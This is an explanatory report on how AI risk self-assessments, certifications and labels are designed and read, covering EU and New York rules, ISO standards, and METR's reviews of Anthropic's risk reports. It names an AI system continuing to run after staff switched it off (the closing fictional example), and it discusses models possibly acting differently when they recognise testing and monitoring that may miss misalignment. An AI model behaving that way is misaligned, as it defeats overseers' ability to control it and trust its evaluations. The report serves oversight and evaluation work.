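In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. That isn't surprising, since candidates who get no notice don't know there is anything to complain about, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

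The auditors hadn't proved these potential violations, but finding 17 where the department found 1 suggests that the department's review was too shallow to be worth much. The city could close the larger gap by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it uses a screening tool and, if it claims to be outside the law, why. The city could then at least investigate false statements.

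### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on companies to assess themselves, including for many systems it calls high-risk, such as AI for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Before selling such a system, its provider must meet requirements covering data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security, and then carry out a conformity assessment to show that it has met them.

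For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as the documentation describes. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. AI that is a safety component in a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which often require a notified body.

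A provider can also judge that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system only tidies up documents before a human decides. The provider has to write down its reasons, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people. Companies have less discretion here than in New York, but here too they first decide for themselves which rules apply.

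After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. On a hiring tool, the mark means that the company selling the tool has declared that it meets the Act's requirements. In ISO/IEC terms, the mark rests on a declaration, not a certification, though many buyers take it for a safety certificate. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell the difference.

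The declaration has some value because authorities can demand the documentation later, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is also good reason not to send every system to an outside assessor. Few assessors are qualified to assess AI, and the Pentagon had problems when it required more assessments than the market could supply. The value of the CE mark will therefore depend on how often authorities check the documentation.

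There isn't much evidence on that yet, because the EU postponed the rules in 2026. The requirements for systems on the list of high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, so providers would have had to assess themselves against requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. Until then, a seller can say it is preparing for the high-risk rules, but buyers should be suspicious of one that claims its hiring tool has already passed them.

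### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies go further and hire a certification body to assess them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. This is full third-party certification, but it certifies a management system, which is the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company has to assess risks, decide how to treat them, consider the effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. The certification body samples records and interviews staff to see whether the company does these things.

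The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for a model or list dangerous things it must refuse to do. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants. Its managers measure this, judge it acceptable, record who approved it and plan another review in six months. The lender could keep its certificate, while a rival whose model wrongly rejects 4% might fail to get one because it kept no records. The first lender is more likely to notice if its model gets worse, which is a benefit, but an applicant would prefer the second lender's model.

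A buyer who sees the certificate should ask about its scope, which may be limited to one division or a few products. The buyer should also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the standard's controls, says which ones it applies and explains why it left out the rest. Neither document contains the results of tests on the model, so the buyer has to request those separately.

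### Good uses for a weak instrument

These tools are still worth using, because many of the people who build or buy AI have never had to think systematically about its risks. A product manager working through ALTAI may realise that nobody can switch the system off, or that no one has decided who will answer complaints. Privacy assessments have taught staff in a similar way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a team with several kinds of expertise complete its questionnaire together. This is good advice for any of the tools, partly because a team often learns more from disagreeing about an answer than from the answer itself. A team that lets an AI assistant draft everything will miss most of this benefit.

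A questionnaire can also be a cheap first filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 40 AI systems, 10 of which have a serious problem, and that a proper review costs £10,000 per system. Reviewing all 40 would cost £400,000. If a questionnaire flags 8 of the 10 problem systems and 6 of the other 30, the company can review only those 14 for £140,000 and find 8 of the 10 problems.

The two it missed are among the 26 systems with good results. If the company also reviews 5 of those at random, for another £50,000, it has only a 35% chance of including at least one of the two. But over several years, the random reviews would show the company how often its filter fails. Without them, it could go on believing that every system with good results is safe.

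The choice of tool depends on what the company doesn't know. A small firm with no record of which AI its staff use could start with the British self-assessment questions. A team designing a new system would learn more from ALTAI. A team that already has a model and suitable data should run tests like those in AI Verify, because such tests can produce an unwelcome result. None of these tools is a good choice for a firm whose real aim is to satisfy a customer, which would do better to ask what evidence would change the customer's decision.

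A user who gets a good result should find out which answers it depends on and test those first. In the pay-case assessment, the department had 38 mitigation points. If the maximum was 46, as in the earlier version of the tool, it needed 37 to earn the deduction, so losing two points to wrong answers would have cancelled it. Losing the deduction would not have changed the level in that case, but it would in others. The user should also go back to every question answered with "unknown" or a guess, and work out what the result would be if the true answer were unfavourable.

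If the result holds up, the user can reasonably do fewer further checks than they would on a system with a poor result. For a tool that suggests meeting times, they could stop there. For one that affects someone's job, income or health, a good result is a reason to move on to tests with real cases and a small, supervised trial, using the questionnaire's answers as a list of claims to check.

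## Judging AI developers' assessments of their own models

Developers often use their most capable AI models internally before anyone else can try them, so the public depends largely on the developers' own reports. Since late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let outsiders review several of its reports. These reviews are some of the best evidence on how far readers can trust a developer's account of its own risks.

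### What developers publish, and what the law requires

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish four main kinds of safety document.

| Document | What it contains | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The dangerous abilities the company will look for, and what it will do if a model has them | The thresholds and the response |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model, usually published at release | Which tests to run and report |
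| Risk report | A judgement of how much risk the company's models posed on a given date | The evidence and the rating |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The claims, and often whether the evidence is sufficient |

Outsiders supply some of the evidence for a developer's assessment. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. But the developer chooses whom to invite and makes the overall judgement itself.

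Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially misleading statements about such risks. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

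In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. A 2025 code of practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and a report on each such model for the European Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for independent evaluations, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

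A company can rewrite the framework it has to follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the latest version of Anthropic's framework abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a second, weaker "compliance framework" contained nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable ground for revising a threshold written for much weaker models, but it also means that a company's claim to have complied with its framework is only as reassuring as the current text.

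### Anthropic's argument for "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined the risk from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

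Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. By then the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the old rating. Its argument has eight main claims, including that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one.

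Another claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody at the company has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence:

- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Its experience with training that was deliberately designed to go wrong suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The way it trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
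- Its tests of the models' behaviour suggest that it is unlikely.

Four modest reasons can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier models suggest a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and that each of the other three reasons cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If those three are independent, the chance falls to about 1%, but if they would all fail for the same reason, they count as only one and the chance is still about 8%.

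Anthropic is open about possible weaknesses in its assessment. It acknowledges that it may underestimate how often models recognise they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it appears. It also warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it scales them up. The company included Claude's review of the assessment, though a review by the developer's own model is still self-assessment.

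### METR agreed, for a different reason

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

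That last doubt is the most damaging, because readers learn little from a company's "low" rating if it would have written "low" either way. A headline such as "independent experts agree that the risk is low" would be accurate but would omit this doubt.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reasons matter. Suppose a company and its reviewer each multiply the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned by the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe.

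| | Chance of misalignment | Chance that a misaligned model succeeds | Risk today | Risk if the next model would succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% |

Two assessments can give the same estimate of the risk from today's model but differ by a factor of ten about the next one. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds when those abilities improve, whereas good evidence that training produces well-behaved models might also apply to the next model. Someone who reads only the shared conclusion can't tell which kind of reassurance they have.

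Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't check the evidence itself. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

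Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It used neither right, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's pre-publication check. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. Still, when a company holds a veto, outsiders can't know whether a harsher review by someone else went unpublished.

### When the evidence fails but the conclusion stands

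An earlier review distinguishes even more clearly between the conclusion and the evidence for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and objected to their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

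METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research. So the rating was probably right, but the survey gave readers little reason to believe it. The review seems to have helped, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared a second review to cover the changes.

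By the autumn, METR and Anthropic disagreed about more than evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed the "early warning threshold" Anthropic had set.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report put the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, which the public could not easily have guessed. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but "less than two" could also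 describe 1.2.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October, five days before METR's misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, but evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

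OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessment | Access | Scope | What the company can redact | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Misalignment | Anything (it redacted nothing) | Anthropic could veto |
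| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, August to October | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | How fast Anthropic is improving its models | Any non-public information | METR controlled its conclusions |
| METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Risk assessments | Narrow categories of sensitive information | No veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Set by each agreement | Set by each agreement | Confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

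Press coverage of the Anthropic arrangement emphasised different columns of this table. Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions. Both are accurate, but a reader of the first article would probably expect to see more of the evidence than a reader of the second.

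METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, also published on 5 November, shows how much a redaction right can remove. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

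Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious argument if faster AI progress is the danger. But the redactions leave the public with METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, and METR said that readers had to rely on it "much more than would be ideal".

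Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should need to trust their scientific judgement as little as possible. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and spot one that is too friendly to the company.

When some information must stay secret, a reviewer can still say how much it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public.

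### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

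Money is less of a problem for METR than access, which only the companies can give. METR took no payment from Anthropic for studying the company's research speed, apart from free use of its models, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Bot Mutiny notes that METR admitted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

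Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access and a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But calling METR no meaningful check goes too far, because it has repeatedly published findings that a company would rather not read. So far it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk, so its candour has caused the company little more than some embarrassment. A harder test will come if METR concludes that the risk is high and that Anthropic should delay a profitable model.

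Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Repeatable tests let a second team check the results, which is hard to do with an impression that METR's staff formed over eleven weeks of conversations.

### Four levels of assurance

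An "independent" review can involve anything from reading one document to working on site for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would let readers tell such reviews apart.

| Level | What the auditors do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend weeks or months on one system, with limited access and many of the company's statements taken on trust | Whether those statements are true |
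| 2 | Look at the whole company as well as its systems, see more internal information and take less on trust | Whether a determined company has hidden something |
| 3 | Work with deeper and more sustained access, and confirm important claims for themselves | Whether a sophisticated deception has succeeded |
| 4 | Verify continuously, with several independent teams looking for active deception | Little, if the methods work, but nobody has yet shown that they do |

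The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

METR's October review probably falls short even of Level 1, because METR worked from a single document and didn't test any systems for it. The embedded team's access looks more like Level 2, but working in the office doesn't establish the level, which depends on what the team verifies and what it has to take on trust. It would help if every published review stated its level, as the Pentagon attaches "Low", "Medium" or "High" to a security score.

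### Reviewing a company against its own framework

METR asked how large the risk was. A narrower question is whether a company did what its safety framework promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" options for checking this, organised under six questions. The answers below illustrate the range.

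| Question | A modest answer | A demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | One firm | Several, with different expertise |
| What do they look at? | Documents the company provides | Internal records, interviews and tests as well |
| How do they judge compliance? | Yes or no for each promise | A graded judgement, with reasons |
| What do outsiders learn? | A short summary | The full findings, apart from necessary redactions |
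| What happens after a bad result? | Managers receive it | The company fixes the problem before its next release |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Also after any major change |

Such reviews are easier to do well than judgements of catastrophic risk. If a framework promises a certain test before each release, a reviewer can look for the test and its date. Homewood and colleagues think reviews would make companies more likely to keep their promises. They also point to drawbacks, including the risk of leaked secrets and damage to a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them.

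A compliance review has the same limitation as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The review should therefore list what the company has removed from its framework since the previous review. Otherwise, a company could get a clean result by deleting a promise it had broken.

### What developers know, and what they have to gain

Developers have good reasons to keep assessing themselves. Their staff trained the models, use them every day and can examine records that no outsider will see in full. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models for its study of research speed. Outside access also creates risks, because every reviewer is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing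 sensitive.

Developers can also assess their models sooner than outside reviewers can. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered, and four weeks after publishing its evaluation of a newer Claude model. If a dangerous ability appears during training, someone inside the company has to notice it that week.

Developers who assess their own models have a lot to lose from a bad result. Anthropic had filed to go public by late October, and a "high" rating would have been awkward to explain to investors. A team that hopes for a "low" rating can stop looking once it has enough evidence to support one.

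Many of the claims are also too vague to test. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are so general that nobody can cleanly verify or disprove them, so the field first needs much more published evidence. There is no agreed observation that would refute "risk is low," as there is for "the model disobeys a direct order in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of this kind." A tester would need roughly 3,000 tasks without a failure to support the second claim, and the result would hold only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Ten claims that specific would give reviewers more to check than another general description of the risk.

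Agreed standards would help, but Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a growing number of inconsistent standards is actively harmful. A company can choose an undemanding one and use the result for safety-washing, which means looking safe without becoming safer. They propose a permanent board, drawing on fields such as aviation and accounting, to keep audit standards up to date as the technology changes. They also want audits to cover the whole process of developing a model, not only the finished product.

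A board could be slow, and the companies it oversees might come to dominate it because they employ many of the experts it would need. But it could start with rules that require no new science. METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November differed in access and in rights to redact, and readers learned the terms only because METR chose to disclose them. A board could require every reviewer to disclose such terms, along with any right of veto and any planned check that the company cancelled.

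## Presenting results so that they are not read as certification

Readers may not know how much an assessment's limits should lower their confidence, even when the assessor prints those limits on the first page. Accounting researchers have studied this problem in audit reports for decades, and others have begun to study labels on AI products. There seem to be no published experiments on the result pages of AI self-assessment tools, so advice on designing them has to come from other fields.

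### How investors read limited assurance

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether investors understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. They recruited 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Everyone read about an imaginary electronics company under pressure to use less fresh water, and saw the same page on its water use. Some then saw an auditor's report that gave limited assurance on the page, and others saw one that gave reasonable assurance. All participants rated, from 1 to 11, their confidence that the page was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

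| Average confidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The students realised that limited assurance was weaker, but this affected their confidence only about half as much as it affected the auditors'. With reasonable assurance, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

In separate ratings under limited assurance, the students were about 0.9 points more confident than the auditors that the information was accurate, but only 0.2 points more confident that it was complete. They seem to have trusted the figures they could see too readily, while accepting that something might be missing.

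Careless reading doesn't explain the students' overconfidence, because they had to answer a question about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue. The limited report also warned that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". Investors who skim a real report may do worse. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* found in an experiment that readers couldn't tell limited from reasonable assurance unless the report compared the two. A comparison therefore helps, but the students had one and were still too confident.

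The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, since auditors can misjudge their own work too. The accounting firm KPMG also helped fund the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, and accounting firms earn more from reasonable assurance. But the main finding probably applies to AI tools, because buyers of AI software are unlikely to know more about assessments than MBA students know about audits. The problem may last a while for companies' sustainability reports. According to Keslio, a website on sustainability reporting, a 2026 EU directive removed the requirement for the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance.

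### When a better explanation is the wrong remedy

Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver the "expectation gap". ACCA, an international accountancy body, surveyed the public and found little evidence that this gap had narrowed since the term came into use. The auditing profession has tended to blame the public for misunderstanding audits, according to a literature review by Quick. But the gap also arises when the public expects something that auditors could reasonably do but the rules don't require, or when auditors fail to do what the rules already require.

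The same distinction is useful for AI tools. A buyer who thinks a questionnaire proves that a chatbot will never give bad advice needs a better explanation. But a buyer may reasonably expect that somebody tried out the chatbot before the tool rated it "ready", and the tool's designer should meet that expectation by adding a test instead of a disclaimer that there wasn't one. If the designer promises to check the documents that companies attach and then doesn't, rewording the result page won't fix the problem.

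### What a label does to trust in AI

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed a sample of 302 people in Switzerland that matched the population in age and gender. Participants rated how much they would trust an AI system, and how willing they would be to use it, in two imaginary situations, one with low stakes, such as recommending music, and one with high stakes, such as approving a loan or diagnosing an illness. The researchers then showed them a real certification label, told them the AI had earned it, and asked the same questions again. Trust and willingness rose in both situations, and more when the stakes were high.

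Since everyone rated the same systems before and after seeing the label, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A more interesting problem is that people may have misunderstood the label. Its 35 criteria fall under four headings, including reliability, where one criterion is that the provider must do what is needed to keep the service running. A patient who sees "reliability" beside a diagnosis could easily think the diagnosis is likely to be right. One of the 12 people the researchers also interviewed wanted the label to include a criterion for how often the AI gives the correct answer.

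de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, also found in three experiments that a label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than plain ones. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to prevent over-reliance by adding detail, because a list of principles is not evidence that a system follows them. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less, so a company that honestly declines to display a badge could lose customers to one that designs its own. The first experiment had only 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, and most of them lived in Germany.

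Not every study finds such an effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites experiments, including one on AI, in which labels made no difference to trust, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also concludes that labels don't always increase trust. One proposed explanation is that a label helps most when people are undecided about a product, and has little effect when they already trust or clearly distrust it. We therefore can't predict how much a badge will increase trust in a particular AI tool.

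The bigger limitation is that neither Scharowski et al. nor de Almeida and colleagues varied how well the AI worked. A label that increased trust equally in good and bad systems would have looked just as successful in their experiments. Their results show that people respond to labels, which is a good reason to use labels carefully, but they don't show that labels help people choose better systems.

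The word "trustworthy" may itself affect how people see AI. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to how they judged three specific situations, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and were more inclined to see it as benevolent. This is weak evidence against names like "AI Trust Score", but "self-assessment answers" is more accurate anyway.

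### Warnings and numerical uncertainty

A disclaimer can change what people think of a product without changing how they use it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning about flattery, or a warning that also described its effects.

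The simple AI notice made no measurable difference. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them slightly less likely to return to it. The largest reported effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, which would put the average person who saw the warning at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label. But the warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

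This finding is only suggestive, because reading a supplier's AI assessment is different from being upset about a quarrel with a friend. It is still a good reason to test a disclaimer by looking at what readers do. If a buyer says a score is "not very reliable" and then signs the same contract without asking for evidence, the disclaimer has had little effect.

Stating uncertainty in numbers seems more promising. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people altogether. Readers saw statistics on subjects such as migration and climate change, with or without an indication of how uncertain they were. They noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust only a little, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than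 as a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in its source.

These findings offer some reassurance to an organisation that worries about looking weak if it admits uncertainty. But the experiments used news articles and official statistics, and readers may be less forgiving of a company that is selling something. And because the experiments measured trust, they don't show that people who see a range make better decisions.

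### What AI tools tell their readers

Most of the AI risk tools described earlier come with honest statements about their limits, but some also have names or result pages that could give a different impression.

| Tool | What its publisher tells users | What the result looks like | How a reader could misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | It is for self-evaluation | A web-shaped chart of seven ratings, with recommendations | A full chart proves that the AI is "trustworthy" |
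| AI Verify | A tested system may still have risks or biases | A report with test results and the company's answers | The Singapore government has verified the system |
| AI Management Essentials (2024 draft) | It is voluntary and does not lead to certification | A planned rating, with advice | The company's AI products have passed |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The level determines which safeguards are compulsory | A level, the scores and a list of requirements | Level I means that the system works well |
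| NIST's framework | It is voluntary, and its companion playbook is not a checklist | No official result | NIST awarded the score that a consultant calculated |

AI Verify has the clearest conflict between its disclaimer and its design. Its publisher says plainly that the tool can't guarantee that a system is safe. But a supplier can truthfully say "we used AI Verify", and a customer who has never seen the disclaimer will probably think the system has been verified. The name would be less misleading if the report's title included who ran the tests, for example "Tests run by the supplier using AI Verify".

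The risk with the British tool depends on how buyers use it. In 2024 the government said it was considering building AI Management Essentials into its procurement policy. If a department required a minimum rating from every bidder, the rating would work as a pass mark despite the disclaimer. The department could avoid this by asking bidders for their answers and checking those that matter for the contract.

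Canada's result page is the best model of the five. It lists what a department has to do next, such as arranging a peer review, so the result looks like the start of the work. The level also measures how much harm the system could do, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. A department can still misuse a low level as a sign of quality, but only by ignoring most of the page.

### Declarations and the EU's rule on labels

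The international standard ISO/IEC 17050 already gives companies a formal way to make a claim about their own products, called a supplier's declaration of conformity, without implying that someone else has checked it. Under the 2004 text of the standard's first part, the supplier identifies itself and the product, lists the requirements that the product meets, gives the date and place, and notes any limits on the declaration's validity. An authorised person signs the declaration. If the supplier marks the product to show that a declaration exists, it must make sure that nobody could confuse the mark with a certification mark. The second part covers the supporting documents that the supplier should keep.

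A supplier's declaration is useful for AI because the supplier has to be specific. Nobody can sign a proper declaration that a chatbot is "responsible", since that isn't a stated requirement. A supplier could declare that version 4.1 of the chatbot deletes customers' messages after 30 days, and a customer could check it. But many readers don't know the difference between a declaration and a certificate, so the supplier should add a sentence such as "We make this claim ourselves, and no independent body has checked it."

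The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) goes further for sustainability labels. Companies may not show consumers such a label unless a public authority established it or it belongs to a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all companies on fair terms, publish its requirements, and be able to withdraw the label from companies that break them. Its owner must develop the requirements with experts and other interested parties. Most importantly, a third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance.

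EU countries have had to apply these rules since 27 September 2026. Germany did so through its unfair competition law, according to EU Ecolabel's *EmpCo Directive to combat greenwashing*. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that there is no transition period, so companies have to remove old labels that don't comply. A company may still display the label of a scheme it owns, as long as a separate organisation does the checking.

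Most AI scores fall outside this rule, which covers only marketing to consumers, and only labels that promote a product, process or company by its environmental or social characteristics. Social characteristics include equal treatment and respect for human rights, so a home-made "Fair AI" badge on a consumer loan app might count as a sustainability label, but a "Secure AI" badge probably wouldn't. Courts will have to decide such cases, and the Commission's answers aren't binding.

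Two other rules cover consumer products in general. EU law already prohibited companies from falsely claiming that a public or private body had approved their products. The new directive also bans them from presenting a feature as special when the law requires it of every competing product. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company may therefore break the law if it advertises a CE mark to consumers as a sign of exceptional quality.

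The directive's approach to labels would also work for AI. Under the directive, a company can show a mark only with independent monitoring, and adding a disclaimer to an unchecked mark is not enough. Publishers of AI self-assessment tools could adopt the same rule in their terms of use without waiting for a new law. Companies could share their answers, but could show a badge only for results that an outsider has checked.

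### Rewriting "AI Trust Score 87/100, Ready"

A fictional company, Larch, sells software that sorts customers' complaints by urgency. It completes a questionnaire with 60 questions and answers yes to 52 of them. The tool calculates 52 / 60, or 87%, and displays "AI Trust Score 87/100, Ready" in a green circle. Larch could publish this page instead:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Product | Complaint sorter, version 4.1, as one energy supplier uses it |
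| Who answered | Larch's product manager and two of its engineers, on 16 November 2026 |
| Outside check | None |
| Answers | 52 "yes", 6 "no" and 2 "not checked" |
| Documents | 18 of the 52 "yes" answers have one, and 34 don't |
| Tests | An engineer from another team tested 5 of those 18 answers, and 4 held |
| Failed test | After staff switched the sorter off, it went on sorting complaints for 40 minutes |
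| Not examined | Complaints in languages other than English, and the outside company's language model inside the sorter |
| Expires | 16 May 2027, or earlier if Larch changes the model or the energy supplier uses it for something else |
| Enough to support | A trial in which staff read every complaint themselves |
| Not enough to support | Letting the sorter close or delay complaints, or telling customers that it is certified |

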